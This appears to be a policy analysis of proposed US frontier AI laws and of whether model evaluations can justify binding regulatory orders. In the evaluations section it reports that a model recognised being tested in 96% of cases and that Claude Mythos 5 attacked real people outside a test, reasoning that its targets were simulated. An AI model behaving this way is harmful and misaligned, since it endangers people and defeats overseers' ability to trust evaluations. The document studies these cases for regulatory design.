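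### Rules that arrive after the models

All three bills leave much of their substance to the regulator, and federal rules take time to write. The July FRONTIER Act gives the regulator 180 days and requires the usual procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft, collects comments and answers the important ones before it issues the final rule. Agencies often miss such deadlines, and a new office would have to hire its staff while writing the rules.

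Some of the bill's duties would start anyway. A large developer would need a framework within a year, even if the regulator had not said what it should contain. But the assessment duty depends on the first licence, for which the bill sets no date. In the Osprey example, if the licensing rules took two years instead of 180 days, the first assessor's report might not arrive until December 2030, almost four years after the bill became law.

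In 1984 Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste, and barred companies from burying untreated waste if the agency missed its deadlines. This gave industry a reason to want the rules on time. An AI law could do the same by making developers follow the strictest safety framework any of them had published until the regulator finished its own standards. Developers would dislike that default enough to help the regulator finish. They might also start publishing weaker frameworks, so the law should use the versions in force on the day the bill was introduced.

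### How much would courts trust the regulator?

If the government blocked a model, the developer would probably sue. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a judge could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. That standard is easier for the government to meet than the one in the old chemicals law, under which the asbestos ban failed.

American courts have often deferred to agencies on technical questions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that buried nuclear waste would release no radiation. It held that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A finding that an AI model could help novices make a virus is that kind of prediction, and should receive similar deference if the regulator explains its evidence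 and responds to the developer's objections.

Courts defer less to the government on what a law means. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves how to read an unclear statute. The July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which leaves important cases unclear. If Osprey slightly raised the chance of a pandemic in the next ten years, the government would argue that the risk was already present. The developer would reply that there was no emergency to justify using emergency powers, and a court might well agree. Congress could settle the question by stating that the Secretary may act on a serious risk no matter when the harm might occur.

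The power to limit the pace of AI development would also have to satisfy *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of great economic importance. SAFE names the power expressly, which should help. A regulator that tried to derive the power from a general duty to keep AI safe would probably lose in court.

### State laws: floor or ceiling?

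Supporters of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, argue that developers should follow one set of rules instead of up to 50. Differing state rules are still a small problem for frontier AI, since California, New York and Illinois use much of the same wording. The problem would grow if other states chose different thresholds or tests.

People who wanted stronger safety rules criticized Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, which included a three-year preemption. Roll Call quoted a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". In *Congress Should Do Something*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

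The July FRONTIER Act was narrower but had no expiry date. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. General laws would still apply, so California could continue its public nuisance case against OpenAI.

The word "new" leaves it unclear whether the act would preempt the three existing state laws. If it did, those laws would lose force as soon as the president signed it, and developers might then legally go without a framework for another year, until federal law required one. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

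By December, the politics had changed, and none of the current bills would displace stronger state laws. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, its Republican sponsor, welcomed the room it leaves for Utah. A weak federal law would also do less damage, because states could continue to improve on it. But developers would lose their strongest reason to support a federal law.

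### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. People who make this charge suspect that leading companies want expensive rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them.

That charge does not fit the July FRONTIER Act well. Its heaviest duties apply only to "very large" developers, so they would fall on the leading companies rather than on most newcomers. A licensing system such as MONITOR's deserves more suspicion, because every covered developer would have to wait for approval and the established companies would have the most experience getting it.

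Industry can also capture a law by weakening it before it passes. Anthropic's October draft was weaker than the bill already in Congress, which makes it better evidence of this kind of capture than of the kind Sacks has in mind, where a company uses regulation to burden its rivals. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other groups had warned senators against this kind of outcome in September, and asked for compulsory independent audits and standards set by the government, "not AI companies".

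Politicians could misuse the system too. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, makes the final decision on emergency orders and does not need the agreement of the official in charge of AI security. The Secretary does not have to explain a provisional order publicly, and courts can review it before a final order only on constitutional claims. If the Secretary used one against a company the president disliked, and the company's model earned $1 billion a month, the company would lose about $1.5 billion in 45 days.

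The Secretary could also protect a favoured company by doing nothing. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the bill does not require the Secretary to respond. Requiring the Secretary to send Congress a written answer within a few days would make it harder to ignore the warning quietly.

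## Whether model evaluations can support a binding decision

A regulator that orders a developer to change or withhold a model has to justify the order, often to a judge. For frontier AI, most of the evidence would come from model evaluations. Developers already use these tests to guide their own choices, but a regulator needs stronger evidence to overrule a developer than to advise one.

### The proposal of 2023

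In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations measure what a model could do, such as exploit flaws in software or help build a weapon. Alignment evaluations measure what it tends to do, for example, whether it resists attempts to shut it down. The group included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It was concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

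"Model evaluation for extreme risks" suggests treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. This rule of thumb avoids the hardest estimate, which is how likely either assumption is to be true.

Test results would inform decisions from the start. Before a large training run, the developer would look for warning signs in smaller models. If it found any, it could delay the run, change the training method or train a weaker model. After training, it could withhold the model or limit who uses it, then widen access as evidence of safety built up. Shevlane and colleagues thought a risky training run might eventually need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator.

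They also warned against trusting the tests too much. One hazard they listed was that a badly managed test could itself cause harm. That happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

### From a score to a legal finding

Suppose a regulator wants to block Osprey, the hypothetical model whose filters usually stop it from helping a novice make a virus. The regulator must draw a conclusion about risk from a test score.

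| Step | What the regulator would have to establish |
|---|---|
| Score | Osprey answers 80% of a set of virology laboratory questions correctly |
| Capability | It can guide someone through difficult laboratory work |
| Route to harm | A novice could use that guidance to make and spread a dangerous virus |
| Likelihood | Enough people would try, and enough would succeed, to make an attack a realistic prospect |
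| Residual risk | With Osprey's filters in place, the risk is still above the legal limit |

Only the score is a measurement, and the regulator has to infer the other four. If it is 80% sure of each inference and they are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The regulator would therefore lose under a law that made it prove danger on the balance of probabilities, even though each inference was probably right. If the law instead made the developer prove safety, the developer would lose on the same evidence, because it can't prove safety when there is a 41% chance of excessive risk.

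### What a score shows about ability

A test can easily miss what a model can do. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts. Testers who let it try once will usually see it fail, but a criminal who lets it try 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review of the field, notes that testers may also give a model less computing time or weaker tools than later users will have. Sometimes nobody yet knows how to get a model to perform at its best. OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its results.

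*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most AI risk evaluations lean towards underestimating the worst case.

Tests also become too easy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, so few were left that could show its limit. If a law had required extra safeguards at a horizon of 24 hours, nobody could have said whether Opus 4.6 needed them.

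Harder tests require a lot of skilled work because testers need to know how long people take to complete the tasks. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that a pre-release model considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, although it does not prove that the model changed its behaviour.

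Bad behaviour in a test needs different treatment. During a test at the same institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A regulator should adopt the same rule, because otherwise developers could dismiss almost any bad result as play-acting.

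A bad test result can support an order against a developer much better than a good result can support a finding that the model is safe. If a model breaks into a test network, it is clearly able to do so, but a failed attempt shows only that these testers did not get it to succeed with the tools they had.

### From ability to harm

Tests can also exaggerate what a model would achieve outside the laboratory. Some of METR's newer tasks require judgement, and models do worse on those than on coding. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, within a year the best recent models had improved on such tasks from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

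*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because employees may give AI unusually messy tasks and the two methods define a task differently, but a developer fighting an order would still cite it.

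This gap matters more for some dangers than for others. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, so a hacking test can resemble a real attack quite closely. Biology tests are less realistic. The *Singapore Consensus* cites research in which models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. That is good evidence of Osprey-like capability, but a novice would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Studies that measure how much models help people are slow and costly, and Ziosi and colleagues found that evaluations with representative numbers of participants are uncommon. Most tests also examine one model alone, although users may connect it to tools or to other models.

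No test of a model can measure the likelihood of an attack, because that depends on the attackers. For biological risk, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) identifies a key gap, the lack of expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack.

Residual risk then depends on safeguards that may have no track record in real use, and their effectiveness can change after the assessment. A developer might loosen a filter after customers complain that it blocks legitimate research, or attackers might soon find a way around it. A legal finding should therefore name the model version and safeguards it covers, and lapse if either changes materially.

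### Capability thresholds

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes thresholds for frontier AI as "predefined notions of risk" that indicate when further action is warranted.

A legal threshold would shorten the argument about Osprey. The regulator would have to establish only the score and the capability, because the legislature would already have decided that a model with that capability needs safeguards. The developer could not avoid this requirement by disputing how many terrorists there are.

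The drawback is that capability thresholds are less closely tied to harm. Ziosi and colleagues contrast them with the limits in aviation and nuclear power, which specify how often a given harm may happen. A capability threshold mostly shows that harm is possible. It often leaves out the circumstances that affect how likely or severe the harm is, which makes any particular safeguard harder to justify. Companies also apply thresholds differently. Some treat them as points at which to stop, and others as a series of levels that require increasingly strict safeguards. Many include no safety margin for errors in the tests.

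*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends deriving thresholds for misuse from expected harm. Lawmakers would decide how much expected harm is tolerable, and analysts would then estimate the level of model ability that would produce that much harm, given how the developer releases the model. The paper uses this method to propose a minimum threshold for cyber risk, though with important uncertainties, and finds less data on biological risk.

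For AI that automates AI research, it proposes a simpler threshold, based on how much the technology speeds up AI progress. Even this speedup is difficult to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company, but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A judge could read such material in private, but outside experts could not check it.

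A model might also be dangerous without crossing any single threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that capabilities may interact in poorly understood ways. A model moderately skilled at both hacking and deception could be more dangerous than a test of either skill alone suggests.

A legal threshold gives developers a reason to train their models for the test. Shevlane and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal and suggest keeping some tests private. A regulator would have to guard those tests well, because someone could also use questions about dangerous abilities to teach a model those abilities.

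At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments set a goal of defining the point at which frontier AI risks become severe without safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that nobody had yet published an authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds. A legislature can act before one exists, but it would have to set its own thresholds.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

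Developers increasingly assess marginal risk, the increase in risk over some baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that safety frameworks are most valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, adds that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk.

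The increase should be an absolute amount. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Developers use several baselines, including people working without AI, the technology of an earlier year, their own previous model and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts these into "pre-AI" baselines, such as the technology of 2023, and "post-AI" baselines, which include the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers do not consistently specify which kind they use.

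The choice can decide the result. Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that raises novices' success rate in a harmless laboratory exercise by more than 10 percentage points. Researchers get these results:

| Help available to the novices | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Internet search without AI | 5% |
| Best model already available | 22% |
| New model | 27% |

The decision depends on the choice of baseline, even when the model and the tests are the same. The new model adds 22 points over the pre-AI baseline, so the regulator must block it, but only 5 points over the post-AI baseline, in which case the developer may release it.

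There is a sensible argument for the post-AI baseline. If people have already downloaded the existing model and can run it themselves, blocking the new one prevents only the last 5 points. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. But that principle assumes that the existing level of risk is acceptable. Nobody has established that for AI, whereas regulators have had decades to do so for trains.

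The post-AI baseline also rises as new models are released. Once the 27% model is on sale, a developer can release one that reaches 32%, then 37%, and never break the law. Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning about this "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk grows although no single release appears to add much. If the baseline includes a developer's own models, the developer can use its last dangerous release to help justify the next one.

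Competition makes this worse. GovAI found that some companies' frameworks let them lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

A law could avoid these problems by setting a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, and applying the limit to every model on the market. In the example, the existing model is 7 points over the limit, so its developer would also have to add safeguards. The regulator could still consider what is already available when choosing a remedy, since an order against a model that thousands of people have copied would achieve little.

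Either baseline requires data that regulators mostly lack. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with a baseline. A law that depends on marginal risk should require developers to run the comparison and publish which baseline they used.

### Five doublings before a rule applies

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the SAFE AI Act, the bipartisan House draft, would take effect 18 months after it became law. At that rate, time horizons would double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase.

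On METR's newest tests, public models could handle tasks that take humans up to 27 hours. If the recent trend continued, that figure would reach 864 hours, or nearly 22 weeks of full-time work, when the rules took effect 18 months later. From 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks models could handle doubled more slowly, about every seven months. At that pace, it would grow roughly sixfold in 18 months, to about 160 hours.

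The trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in either direction would put the increase over 18 months between about 23-fold and 47-fold. The horizons of individual models were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

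A model that can complete tasks 32 times as long is not necessarily 32 times as able or as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that models progressed much more easily from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The fastest progress may also be limited to a few fields. The research group Epoch AI found that acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

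Forecasts are a poor way for legislators to close the gap. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon of any model at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, Cotra thought this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours comes from a harder set of tasks, so it does not show which guess was closer. A law that had used either number as its threshold could easily have covered every new model or none.

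A statute that names a particular test or score is therefore likely to be out of date when it takes effect. The EU's duty to use "state-of-the-art" evaluations should stay current longer, provided that officials can quickly say which tests qualify. Reviewing each model causes less delay, since a 30-day review lasts only about a quarter of one doubling period.

### Deciding on weak evidence

Regulators in other fields act on uncertain evidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses very uncertain accident estimates, and the Food and Drug Administration sometimes accepts indirect evidence that a drug works. AI regulators could reasonably do the same. But they have fewer ways than those agencies to discover their mistakes, which is a reason to match the severity of a decision to the strength of the evidence.

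Suppose a model might have a weakness that would lead to $50 billion of harm if nobody dealt with it. A measure is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm it prevents multiplied by the probability that the weakness exists. The costs and effects below are invented.

| Decision | Cost | Share of the harm it prevents | Worthwhile if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report test results | $100,000 | 1% | 1 in 5,000 |
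| Delay release by a month for more tests | $80 million | 20% | 1 in 125 |
| Add safeguards | $400 million | 80% | 1 in 100 |
| Refuse release | $5 billion | 100% | 1 in 10 |

A regulator might not be able to tell from an evaluation whether the probability is 2% or 8%. The regulator can still act, because either figure would justify the first three measures but not a refusal.

Refusal looks even harder to justify if safeguards are available. It would cost $4.6 billion more than adding them and would prevent the remaining $10 billion of harm, so the probability would have to exceed 46%. If users can remove the safeguards, as they can with an open-weight model, the threshold falls back to 10%. The regulator therefore needs to know how well the safeguards work as much as how dangerous the model is.

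A duty to report doesn't require a finding of danger. Developers should have to report inconclusive results as well as alarming ones, because inconclusive results from several companies may together reveal a pattern.

A delay makes sense when more testing could answer a specific question, such as whether testers can still get past a filter after the developer has repaired it. The regulator should name the question and the test. If no available test could answer the question, the delay is effectively a refusal, and the regulator should have to justify it as one.

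When an evaluation neither establishes a danger nor rules it out, the natural response is to add safeguards. Several developers did this in 2025 after inconclusive tests on biological weapons. A law could require developers to add safeguards in such cases and to show that they work, which testers can check more directly than the likelihood of an attack.

A refusal needs either stronger evidence or a different burden of proof. The strongest evidence would be direct observation of dangerous behavior. For example, testers might repeatedly get complete and dangerous instructions from a model with all its release safeguards switched on, or the model might keep attacking outside computers after its developer had tried to correct it. Without such evidence, a regulator can defend a refusal only if the legislature has put the burden of proof on the developer, as American drug law does. The regulator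 would then sometimes keep safe and useful models off the market, and the legislature would have to accept this when it wrote the law.
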